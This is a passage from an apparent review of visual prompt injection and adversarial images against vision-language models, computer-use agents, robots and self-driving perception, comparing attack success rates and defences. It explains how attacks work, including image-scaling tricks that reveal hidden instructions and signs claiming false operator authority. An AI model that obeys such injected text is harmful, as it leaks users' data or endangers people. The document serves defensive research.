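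The effect of legibility probably applies to agents too. The gap between text and pictures may not apply, because an attacker can inject a request that looks harmless, such as attaching a file to an e-mail. A model that refuses to help with a crime might not refuse that request.

### Orders that appear when an image shrinks

Software often shrinks a large image before sending it to a model, which normally makes text harder to read. Halving a screenshot's width turns 12-pixel text into 6-pixel text, and most injections in the April study failed at that size. But in 2025 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated an image whose instructions become visible only after the image is shrunk.

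If a program shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from every block of 16, an attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can draw letters using only those pixels. At full size, the changes affect about 6% of the picture and may look like faint speckles. Shrinking the picture removes the other 94% and leaves only the letters.

Most programs blend neighbouring pixels. Each pixel $y$ in the small picture is then a weighted sum of pixels $x_i$ in the large one, and the attacker looks for the smallest changes $\delta_i$ that shift $y$ by the desired amount $\Delta$:

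$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \min_{\delta}\sum_i \delta_i^2 \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \sum_i w_i\delta_i = \Delta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \sum_i \delta_i^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the program keeps only one of the 16 pixels, that pixel's weight is 1 and the total squared change is $\Delta^2$. If it averages all 16 equally, each weight is 1/16 and the total is $16\Delta^2$. The attacker then has to change every pixel in the block by $\Delta$, so the letters are as visible in the large picture as in the small one. The attack works best on programs that give a few pixels most of the weight.

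This attack should be easier to use on a picture uploaded directly than on one inside a web page. The browser may already have resized the picture on an agent's screen, and scrolling by one pixel can change which pixels the program keeps. In the simple example, only one of 16 possible alignments would reveal the letters clearly. Still, a person checking the original image wouldn't see the instruction, so the attack avoids the main weakness of the pop-ups in VPI-Bench.

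### Injection rates in the laboratories' own tests

The models tested in VPI-Bench are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer figures come mainly from system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with their models. In its cards, Anthropic reports results separately by type of task, number of attempts and whether safeguards are on.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. With up to 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding test, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, so a model's robustness on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its robustness on another.

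In September, Anthropic published much lower rates in its card for Claude Fable 5.1. The security company Gray Swan supplied Shade, an automated attacker that refines its injections through trial and error. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios. The safeguards were probes that check the results of an agent's actions for injections before the model acts on those results. "Thinking" means the model reasons in writing before it acts.

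| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93% | 5 of 14 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.57% | 4 of 14 | 3.29% | 5 of 14 |
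| Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 4.86% | 7 of 14 | 1.04% | 4 of 14 |

An average over all attempts can hide a scenario where a model is more vulnerable. Opus 5 with thinking failed in only five of 2,800 attempts, but all five were in the same scenario, where the attack succeeded 2.5% of the time. An attacker who targeted that scenario would need about 40 tries on average to succeed.

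Anthropic also tested browser agents. Professional attackers wrote injections for 110 scenarios while testing them on an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran each scenario ten times on newer models. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.09% against Opus 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which also check each proposed action, no attempts succeeded against either model. With only 110 scenarios, this result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios. The agents read some of the pages as text, so these tests don't isolate attacks through pixels either.

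The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had earlier reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The later breaches without safeguards suggest that the surrounding software was partly responsible for that result. The article also reported that, in a general injection test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5.

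All these rates depend on the strength of the attacker. For the coding test in the same card, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so the test partly measures how well the attacker transfers between models. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Without probes, the success rate per attempt rose from 9.3% to 56.9% against Fable 5.1 and from 2.7% to 90.9% against Opus 5 with thinking. Anthropic considers this attacker far more powerful than a realistic one because it was trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. But the card gives no results for a similarly improved attacker on computer use, so the 0.07% may be due as much to the old attacker's weakness as to the model's robustness.

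The results for Fable 5.1 include some answers from an older Claude model, which responds when Fable 5.1's classifiers for dangerous cyber or biology content block a request. This happened in 10% of the computer-use requests, and one of the two successful attacks succeeded against the older model.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) gives a related reason to be careful with low scores. The company's latest models already do so well on common robustness tests that the tests reveal little, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

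### How a screen differs from a street

An image on a screen reaches an agent without passing through a camera, so the attacker doesn't have to allow for rain, glare or a steep viewing angle. The image also doesn't have to be printed, a step that roughly halved the successes of the PhysPatch stop-sign patches. Its position and size can still vary, because windows move and software resizes screenshots. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* describes an earlier attack, Chameleon, that optimises a pattern to work at different positions and beside different content. A plain written instruction doesn't need this optimisation as long as the agent can read it.

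Attacks on computer-use agents are also much easier to repeat than attacks on robots. If 10,000 agents read an attacker's e-mail and each has a 0.07% chance of obeying it, about seven will obey. Someone attacking delivery robots would need to print thousands of signs, or find a place that thousands of robots pass. An attacker can practice on their own copy of a commercial agent, although the company may notice a long series of failed injections.

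An agent, however, can wait for the user to confirm a payment, whereas a car approaching a crosswalk has to act within seconds. Some mistakes are also reversible, since a user can cancel an order or restore a deleted file from a backup. But about three-quarters of the VPI-Bench cases involve leaking private information, and a user can't undo the leak of a bank account number.

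## How the defences compare

A misleading sign or screenshot has to pass through several stages before it causes a wrong action, and a defence can act at any of them. Engineers can change the image encoder, edit the picture before the model receives it, train the model to treat text in the scene differently, or check the model's proposed action. Most published tests use attacks made against undefended models, so the measured gains are closer to best cases than to predictions of how well the defences will work in use.

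### Making CLIP less sensitive to written words

One defence that takes little compute changes the names CLIP compares pictures with and leaves its image encoder unchanged. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, trained one artificial word, represented as a list of numbers, and put it before every object name. Without this prefix, CLIP places a picture of a dog wearing a tag that reads "mouse" close to the phrase "a photo of a mouse". The prefix should make the phrase match pictures of the animal but not pictures of the written word.

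The training balances two errors:

$$L = L_{\text{defence}} + 3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

$L_{\text{defence}}$ is large when CLIP, using the prefixed names, mislabels a picture with a wrong word on it. $L_{\text{identity}}$ is large when the prefix changes CLIP's answers for the same picture without the word.

The prefix raised accuracy from 46.8% to 64.5% on photographs of objects with real misleading labels, and from 34.6% to 44.2% on pictures with digitally added words. On ordinary pictures, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 60.9%. The prefix also helped an object detector built on CLIP, without further training. The simulated household robot that fetched stickers compares pictures with a phrase in much the same way, so it could probably use one too.

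Dyslexify, by Hufe and colleagues, acts inside the image encoder, on the attention heads that pass information about written words to the class token. It ranks the heads by how much of their attention falls on text and tries switching them off in that order. If switching off a head doesn't improve accuracy on pictures with misleading words, the head stays on. The search ends when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by one percentage point, or when switching off a head has failed to help ten times in a row.

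This raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model's size, on pictures with a wrong name printed on them. It also made the models worse at reading text. Accuracy on a word-recognition test fell by 8 to 30 points, and one model went from about 66% to 36%.

Liu and colleagues, in their work on concept localisation, find text-reading heads with far less data. They choose many random directions in the space of each head's output and calculate how much each tile of the picture contributes to a direction:

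$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

Here $s_j$ is the head's raw attention score for tile $j$, and $A_j$ is the share of attention the tile receives. $V_j$ measures how far the tile's content points in the chosen direction, and $F$ is the attention-weighted average of $V_j$ over all tiles. A tile scores highly if the head attends to it and it contains more of the feature than average. If the high scores fall mainly on tiles with writing, the head probably reads text. The search needs 1,280 pictures and takes less than a minute.

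The table compares the three methods on the same five sizes of CLIP, with Dyslexify limited to the same small amount of data. The figures are average accuracies on pictures with misleading text. The first three columns cover datasets made up largely of pictures of objects with sticky notes, and the second and third of these datasets have fewer than 200 pictures each.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Words added by an image editor |
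|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Concept localisation | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% |

Concept localisation did best in every column, and all three methods scored between 81.0% and 81.4% on unedited pictures.

The benefit almost disappears in full VLMs. When Liu and colleagues switched off the corresponding heads in seven of them, average accuracy under attack rose by 0.01 to 1.7 points. The same change shifted accuracy on clean pictures by up to 0.6 points, though they call the gains substantial. The benefit is probably small because a VLM usually passes every tile to its language model, so the text can still reach the model by other routes. Hufe and colleagues expect the same limitation for Dyslexify, which protects only the class token.

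Hufe and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack. They consider one infeasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise text, as they could the pixels of a patch. That seems wrong, because the CHAI search for signs needed only the model's answers. An attacker could likewise try different words, fonts and positions on a defended copy of CLIP and keep whatever works. The scores for Defense-Prefix and concept localisation also come from fixed sets of images.

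### Removing text before the model sees it

A much simpler method, blurring any text that a detector finds in the picture, did better than Dyslexify in Hufe and colleagues' own comparison. Accuracy on pictures with misleading words was 69% to 81% with blurring and 67% to 79% with Dyslexify, and blurring changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.3 points. But the detector has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify adds no work once the attention heads are switched off.

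*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested masking on a robot's planner. The VLM received photographs of a tabletop with toy fruit and vegetables and had to choose an item and a coloured basket for it. A printed note on the tabletop was meant to change that choice. The researchers wrote 20 such notes, plus a control note that wished the reader a nice day. The control never produced the attacker's outcome. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

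| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to the model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Masking all detected text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Masking stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, but the trials reused the same 60 pictures. The text detector therefore had to find text in only 60 pictures, all showing flat printed notes in a fixed place. Even with a perfect score on those, it could still miss about 5% of similar pictures. Text that is handwritten, seen at a steep angle or set in a decorative font would presumably be harder to detect. Samarakoon and colleagues leave optimised attacks to future work and warn that masking could impair tasks such as reading a medicine label.

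QuISE, by Lu and colleagues, is designed to edit only the text that matters. In a preliminary test with two VLMs, changing the look of misleading text, such as by blurring or rotating it, raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 64.6%. Changing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean pictures.

QuISE first prompts the VLM to identify text in the picture that could affect the answer to the user's question. It then makes two copies of the picture and replaces that text with different words unrelated to the question or the scene. If the VLM gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer for the original picture.

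Across four VLMs, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by misleading text and introduced errors in 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been correct despite the text. The attacks came from existing benchmarks and were not written to defeat QuISE.

The fallback is meant to protect questions that require reading. If someone asks what a jar's label says, the two copies contain different words, so the answers differ and QuISE returns to the original picture. However, this would not work when the model has to decide what a car should do next. If a genuine sign directs traffic to detour left and the copies replace that instruction with irrelevant words, the model might answer "go straight" for both. QuISE would then accept that answer, and the car would not take the detour.

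### Removing patches, and what a guarantee covers

A text detector won't find an adversarial patch that contains no letters, but the model's attention may reveal one. When Xu and colleagues attacked OpenVLA, most of the attention from the instruction's words in the first layer went to the patch, whereas a square of random noise changed the attention very little. A defence could look for such a concentration and cover that region, but an attacker who knew this could optimise the patch to attract less attention.

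Compressing the picture can destroy fine patterns. Chang and colleagues optimised faint noise over a whole image, with full access to the model, and made an image-editing agent follow misleading instructions 94.2% of the time. JPEG compression cut this to 3.6%. When they optimised the noise to change less under compression, the rate was still only 8.0%. A printed patch would probably survive compression better, since its colours can be much stronger and its pattern coarser.

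Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Double masking, for example, assumes that the attacker has a single patch of limited size. The defender prepares a set of plain masks so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The system runs the model once with each mask and accepts the answer if all the runs agree, because the patch was hidden in at least one of them.

If the answers disagree, the system pairs each mask that led to a minority answer with each of the other masks in turn. It accepts a minority answer only if no second mask changes it. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

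The guarantee applies to any picture that the model answers correctly under every pair of masks when there is no attack. A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the model then gives the right answer. If the right answer is in the minority, the model keeps giving it under the first mask that hides the patch, whatever the second mask covers. With 36 masks, the model has to run at least 36 times per picture, which is too slow for most VLMs in a moving car.

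The proof doesn't depend on what the patch shows, so it would also cover a small misleading sign. It doesn't cover two signs in different places or one larger than the masks allow for. More importantly, it is available only when no small part of the picture determines the right answer, so it isn't available in front of a real stop sign, where one small part should determine what the car does.

Chang and colleagues claim a different guarantee for their own defence, based on randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If there are two possible answers, a share $p$ of the noisy copies gives the leading one and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then no change to the picture smaller than

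$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of all squared changes in pixel values.

With noise of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 90% agreement, $R$ is about 0.32. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, so the guarantee would not cover even one pixel of a white letter on a black sign. It is useful against faint noise but not against text that a person could read from across a street.

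### Training the model to resist

Xu and colleagues also tried to make OpenVLA's image encoder resistant to patches. They trained a new encoder $E$ to imitate the original encoder $E_0$ by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is a clean camera image and $v\oplus\delta$ is the same image with a patch. The first term preserves the encoder's normal output. The second teaches it to produce that output even when a patch is present. The training used a changing series of patches from their attack, EDPA, and started a new patch from random noise every 1,000 steps.

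The table shows average task success in the LIBERO simulations. UADA and UPA are attacks from the 2024 study of OpenVLA. UPA pushes the arm off its intended direction.

| Condition | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 75% | 73% |
| Random noise | 53% | 73% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34% |
| UADA | 3% | 22% |
| UPA | 3% | 39% |

Retraining the encoder made random noise almost harmless and lowered the success rate without a patch by less than two percentage points. But the robot still failed about two-thirds of its tasks under EDPA, and 91% of those in the Long suite. After retraining, the older UADA patches did more damage than EDPA's, so the encoder may have partly specialised in resisting the patches it was trained on. Xu and colleagues do not state whether they optimised the test patches again on the retrained encoder. If they didn't, an adaptive attacker could probably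 cause more failures.

Developers can instead defend against written orders by training a model to rank the user's instructions above text in the scene. They give it examples in which the two conflict and reward it for following the user. In the sorting test by Samarakoon and colleagues, the model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. The models had noticed the notes, which suggests that how they rank instructions is the right problem to work on.

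A defence that ranks instructions has to rank them by their actual source, not by the source or authority stated in their text. Notes written as if they came from an operator, a system update or a safety rule succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini. Notes that only labelled a basket never succeeded. Stating the sorting rule in the user's command made these two models more vulnerable overall, apparently because it gave the notes a rule to replace.

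Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention. They write that it obeyed the note whenever its explanation mentioned one, but their figures contradict this. Qwen explicitly rejected the note in about 345 trials and obeyed it in 90, so it obeyed in about 21% of the trials where it took a position on the note, compared with about 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Qwen therefore seems to have been both less attentive to text and better at ranking instructions. These figures are approximate because they rely on a keyword search.

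Adding a warning to the prompt is easier than training the model and worked well here, except that GPT-4o still followed two of the notes in every trial when the command included the sorting rule. In the SCAM tests with sticky notes, a warning made little difference. Perhaps an order is easier for models to ignore than a word that could be the object's name. Stronger reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for training either, since *Devil in the Lens* found that models with stronger reasoning were not necessarily better at resisting text in the scene.

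Training can make attacks succeed very rarely, as it did in Anthropic's tests of its recent models, but a stronger automated attacker succeeded much more often in the coding test.

### Checks around the model

A system can also limit what a misled model can do, for example by separating instructions from data. A planning model receives only the user's request and decides which facts it needs. A second model looks at the picture and answers from a fixed list, such as whether a roof is empty, crowded or obstructed. A sign could still make the second model report a crowded roof as empty, but it could not add a new destination to a drone's plan.

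This would suit a shopping agent, because the model that reads the page would only need to return names and prices. It is harder to apply when a user asks an agent to do whatever an e-mail requests, since the task depends on instructions from someone else.

A model can also review the plan. In the sorting test, a second call to the model received the photograph, the user's command and the proposed plan, but not the earlier conversation. This review reduced attack success by 85% to 100%. However, the reviewer was the same model that had proposed the plan, and it saw the same note. Most of the attacks that still succeeded claimed authority or invoked safety, probably because they misled the reviewer too.

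A check that uses a distance sensor or a map doesn't rely on signs, so it could have overruled the VLM in the robotic car or the Clemson tests. Speed and force limits can make a robot arm less dangerous even when a patch controls its direction. These experiments didn't run their models with such checks in place, so they don't show how many attacks the checks would stop.

These checks can only reject actions that look physically wrong, so they would not stop a robot from delivering the wrong medicine at a safe speed.

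The system can ask a person when there is time. For example, a computer-use agent can ask before it sends a file, and a delivery robot can call a remote operator when a sign contradicts its route. The agent's request has to show the actual recipient and file, because the agent's summary may repeat the attacker's explanation. The agent also has to ask sparingly, because a person who has to approve every click will soon stop reading the requests.

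### Why a car cannot ignore all writing

The defences that block text most completely are the least suitable for vehicles, because a car has to read detour signs and obey a road worker who holds up a board. Burbano and colleagues, who developed CHAI, therefore argue that filtering text or switching off visual input would remove the abilities that justify using a VLM. They note that autonomous vehicles already struggle with road workers who direct traffic with signs.

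They also object to accepting instructions only from authenticated sources. That can work for a smart speaker that serves a known household, but a stranger on a public street or in a disaster zone may have an urgent and legitimate instruction. In their view, the machine has to judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task.

Chang and colleagues made the best attempt at a defence that judges whether the text in an image is helpful or misleading. It calls the VLM three times. The first call transcribes every instruction and symbol in the image. The second compares them with the user's request and a set of safety rules, then labels them "helpful" or "misleading". The third plans the action, following the user and ignoring the text if the label is "misleading", or following the text and dropping the user's instruction if it is "helpful".

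They compared this with other defences on an image-editing agent that used GPT-4o. The ranges cover seven styles of inserted text.

| Defence | Followed misleading text | Followed helpful text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5–29% | 17–65% |
| Conventional text recognition | 1–5% | 24–36% |
| Transcription by a VLM | 2–14% | 65–78% |
| Filter that removes all instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Transcribe, then judge | 1–5% | 81–100% |

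The filter blocked every attack but also every useful warning, as Burbano and colleagues had feared. Transcribing and judging kept most of the useful warnings but let a few attacks succeed.

Transcription and a judge both seem necessary. When Chang and colleagues gave seven models transcription without a judge, six followed misleading text more often than before, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rising from 5.5% to 36.0%. With a judge but no separate transcription, Gemini and Claude followed almost no helpful text. With both steps, the models followed misleading text at most 3.3% of the time, and six of the seven followed at least 90% of helpful text.

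These results are encouraging, but they are far from showing that the defences would work on the road. The only helpful texts in the comparison were a copyright warning and a request not to edit the picture. A model could obey both by doing nothing, whereas a detour sign requires a car to choose a different route. Chang and colleagues did show their method obeying a "road closed" sign and ignoring a billboard that ordered a turn, but only in single examples using edited street photographs. They also acknowledge that making three calls in sequence may be too slow for driving.

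They discuss adaptive attacks on written signs but did not test any. An attacker would presumably try to write a sign that the judge accepts, and would gain a lot by succeeding, because the system then drops the user's instruction altogether. A false "road closed" sign can contain the same words as a real one, so the judge can't tell them apart by reading alone. It needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a list of current roadworks, cones across the lane or the behaviour of other cars.

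Authentication can help here without being compulsory. If a road authority's digital notice confirms the closure, the car can follow the sign with more confidence. If there is no notice, it can still slow down and look for other evidence. This answers the objection about strangers in an emergency, because the car still gives some weight to unsigned instructions.

The car can also require stronger evidence before following an instruction that would make it less careful. A sign alone might be enough to make it slow down or take another safe route, but should never be enough to make it drive towards a person its sensors have detected. This rule would have blocked the most dangerous orders in the CHAI tests, including the one to the robotic car, but it would not block false stops and detours. The rule also cannot treat every traffic law as unbreakable, because road workers sometimes have to wave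 cars across a solid line.

A household robot can often decide from the user's request whether it needs to read text. An encoder such as the one in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* could then switch between reading labels and ignoring them. A car can't decide in advance, because it has to read a sign to determine whether the sign matters.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

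A filter that looks accurate in a test can be nearly useless on the road, where almost every sign is genuine. Take an invented case in which one sign in 100,000 is malicious. A filter catches 90% of the malicious signs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 signs, it flags on average 0.9 malicious ones and 1,000 genuine ones. The probability that a flagged sign is malicious is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0009$$

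or about one in 1,100.

If the filter caught every attack, still only one in 1,000 of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct at its current detection rate, it could wrongly flag only about one genuine sign in 111,000.

Whether false alarms matter depends on what the car does with a flagged sign. If it ignores flagged signs, it will ignore about 1,100 genuine signs for every malicious one it catches, and some of those will be stop signs. If it calls a remote operator, a car that passes 200 signs a day will call twice a day, and the operator will almost always find nothing wrong. But if the car only compares the flagged sign with its map and other sensors, even a thousand false alarms may do little harm.

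A second check can sharply reduce the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first filter and its errors are independent, the two checks will both flag about ten genuine signs and 0.81 malicious ones out of 100,000, so one joint flag in 13 will be correct. Two filters that both react to unusual lettering would do worse, because they would tend to flag the same genuine signs. A text filter and a map are more likely to make different mistakes.

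The same arithmetic applies to defences that change the model without flagging anything. Defense-Prefix raised accuracy by 17.7 points on pictures with real misleading labels and lowered it by 0.64 points on ordinary ones. If every error mattered equally, it would improve overall accuracy only when more than about 3.5% of pictures contained misleading text. In a shop full of printed packaging, the share might exceed that without any attacker. On a road where attacks are very rare, such a defence is justified only if an error caused by an attacker does much more harm than an ordinary one.

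The invented rate of one in 100,000 is also an average over all signs. An attacker can put one sign at a busy junction, where every passing car will encounter it. If a filter shared confirmed attacks between machines, the first correct alarm could protect those that come later.

### Which defences match which attacks

The table shows the effect of each defence on the four types of attack. "Untested" means none of the studies named in the comparison measured that defence against that type of attack. Double masking's guarantee holds only under the conditions above.

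| Defence | Misleading label | Order in the scene | Misleading picture | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix | CLIP accuracy on real labels: 47% → 65% | Not applicable to CLIP | Untested | Untested |
| Dyslexify | CLIP accuracy up 17–22 points | Not applicable to CLIP | Untested | Untested |
| Concept localisation | CLIP accuracy up 17–27 points; VLMs up 0–2 points | Untested | Untested | Untested |
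| Blurring or masking text | CLIP accuracy up 19–33 points | Attack success: 5–29% → 0% | Untested | Untested |
| QuISE | Corrects 68–75% of errors in VLMs | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Double masking | Guaranteed if small | Guaranteed if small | Guaranteed if small | Guaranteed if small |
| Retrained encoder | Untested | Untested | Untested | OpenVLA task success under EDPA: 0% → 34% |
| Warning in the prompt | Little effect | Attack success: 5–29% → 0–7% | Untested | Untested |
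| Second call to check the plan | Untested | Attack success: 5–29% → 0–4% | Untested | Untested |
| Transcribe, then judge | Untested | Attack success: 5–29% → 1–5% | Untested | Untested |
| Map, sensor or human check of the action | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

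## Whether vision-language models make perception easier or harder to attack

If VLMs resist the shadows and patches that mislead older networks, carmakers could make perception safer by switching to them. Two studies have tested this directly, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) reports that VLMs lose under 8% of their accuracy on average, while conventional networks lose 33% to 74%. Liang and colleagues conclude that VLMs can be as vulnerable as the detectors they would replace.

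### Six fine-tuned VLMs and three older attacks

MohajerAnsari and colleagues gave six VLMs three driving tasks. The models had to name German traffic signs, choose whether to steer straight, left or right in simulated road scenes, and detect cars in other simulated scenes.

Before any special training, the models named only 1% to 31% of the signs correctly. They chose the correct direction in 21% to 51% of the scenes, while guessing among three equally common directions would score 33%. They did better at detecting cars, with 61% to 92% accuracy. The team then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of each task.

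The three attacks came from earlier research: a carefully shaped shadow cast on a sign, a patch on the road that looks like dirt and is meant to mislead lane-keeping systems, and a pattern painted on a car to hide it from detectors. The table compares accuracy on ordinary and attacked pictures, averaged over the six VLMs, each fine-tuned separately for the task.

| Task and attack | Model | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures |
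|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, shadow | YOLOv5 classifier | 94.9% | 55.8% |
| Signs, shadow | ViT-small | 96.2% | 23.1% |
| Signs, shadow | Six VLMs | 95.2% | 82.5% |
| Lanes, road patch | CLRerNet | 90.9% | 50.5% |
| Lanes, road patch | Six VLMs | 95.3% | 87.5% |
| Vehicles, camouflage | YOLOv5 detector | 97.0% | 62.3% |
| Vehicles, camouflage | Six VLMs | 95.2% | 89.8% |

The VLMs lost an average of 8.7 percentage points, slightly more than the paper's headline figure, and one model lost 15.8 points on signs. Still, the gap between the VLMs and the conventional networks is large.

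The paper doesn't report optimising any attack against a VLM or name one as a target. It describes the attacks as black-box and "unseen", meaning that no model had trained on them. It also cites earlier results in which accuracy fell to about 2% for the conventional networks that the attacks were designed to mislead. The other conventional networks scored 23% to 62% under attack, and the VLMs averaged 83% to 90%.

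We would expect this order if an attack weakens as the model under test becomes less like its original target. This is only a likely explanation, because the paper doesn't specify which networks the team used to optimise its own copies of the attacks. The results show only that the VLMs resisted attacks designed for other models, so an attacker who had a copy of the VLM might still succeed.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of language. The VLMs are much larger than the conventional networks and were trained on far more images. A useful control would have been a VLM's image encoder fine-tuned as an ordinary classifier, with no language model attached. If it had resisted the shadows as well as the full VLMs did, the benefit would have come from the encoder's size or training.

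### Eleven models, each with its own patch

Liang and colleagues used white-box access to optimise a separate patch for each of eleven models, so no model was tested with an attack borrowed from another. Three were conventional detectors, which recognise a fixed list of objects, and three were open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object is named in a text prompt. The other five were small VLMs with 1.3 to 3.1 billion parameters, suited to running on a device.

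Each model had to draw a box around the only person in a picture. The patch was meant to prevent a correct box, and it covered the middle of the person's body but left the head and limbs visible. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together.

The researchers scored each patch by its conditional attack success rate, the share of pictures on which the model failed among those it had handled correctly when a plain grey square replaced the patch.

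For example, InternVL3-2B correctly located the person in 305 of 999 street pictures with the grey square. With the optimised patch, it failed on 35.4% of those 305, or about 108. If the researchers had also counted the other 694 pictures, and the model had failed on all of them again, the failure rate would have been 80%, mostly because this model is bad at finding pedestrians. It located fewer people without any square, about 276, perhaps because the square made some of them stand out.

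The table's first four columns of figures come from pictures similar to those used to make the patches. The last column comes from the Waymo street pictures, which the researchers did not use to optimise the patches. The rates with the grey square are all zero because of how the researchers selected the pictures.

| Model | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere | All failures, Waymo |
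|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 86.1% |
| YOLO26s (detector) | 65.3% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 38.7% |
| RT-DETRv2 (detector) | 61.9% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 80.4% |
| GDINO-Tiny (open-vocabulary) | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% | 62.1% |
| GDINO-Base (open-vocabulary) | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 40.2% |
| YOLO-World (open-vocabulary) | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 25.3% |
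| InternVL3-2B (VLM) | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B (VLM) | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (VLM) | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% | 39.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B (VLM) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 (VLM) | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% | 9.6% |

The ranges overlap, so choosing a VLM doesn't guarantee better protection. But on average the VLMs failed on 31% of the pictures, compared with 57% for the six detectors. On the Waymo pictures, the averages were 21% and 55%. Liang and colleagues emphasise the overlap more than this difference.

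However, the attack may have been a poor fit for the three VLMs that did best. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B produce a special token before they give a box, so a patch can suppress the box by making that token unlikely. The other three write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always produce a box. A patch optimised to move their coordinates might have worked much better than one optimised to prevent a box.

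The scores also depend heavily on the wording of the request and the confidence threshold. Rewording the request to MiniCPM-V 4.6, with the patch unchanged, raised its failure rate from 9.2% to as much as 42.7%. Rewording the request to InternVL3-2B cut its rate from 57.7% to 28.0%. GDINO-Base failed on 54.9% of pictures at its usual confidence threshold but only 3.6% at the lowest one, where it would presumably raise more false alarms. The order of the models in the table is therefore not a reliable ranking.

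### A missing box and a misplaced one

Liang and colleagues argue that later parts of the system can detect only one of the three kinds of failure, a missing box, because a misplaced box looks like any other answer.

A missing box can reveal an error when the system has other evidence that there is something to find. If a user asks a robot to follow a particular person and the VLM returns no box, the robot can stop and search again. A car on an apparently empty street has no such evidence, and an empty answer there is normally correct. Every picture in the experiment contained a person, but on a real road a missing box would reveal the error only if the car had been tracking the pedestrian or another sensor had detected them.

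A box that covers only the patch on a person's body can still be dangerous, because some systems estimate distance from the height of the box. Suppose a person is 10 metres ahead and their correct box is 160 pixels tall, but the patch is only 30 pixels tall. If the system takes the small box for a whole person, it will estimate that they are about 53 metres away, more than five times the real distance, and the car might brake too late.

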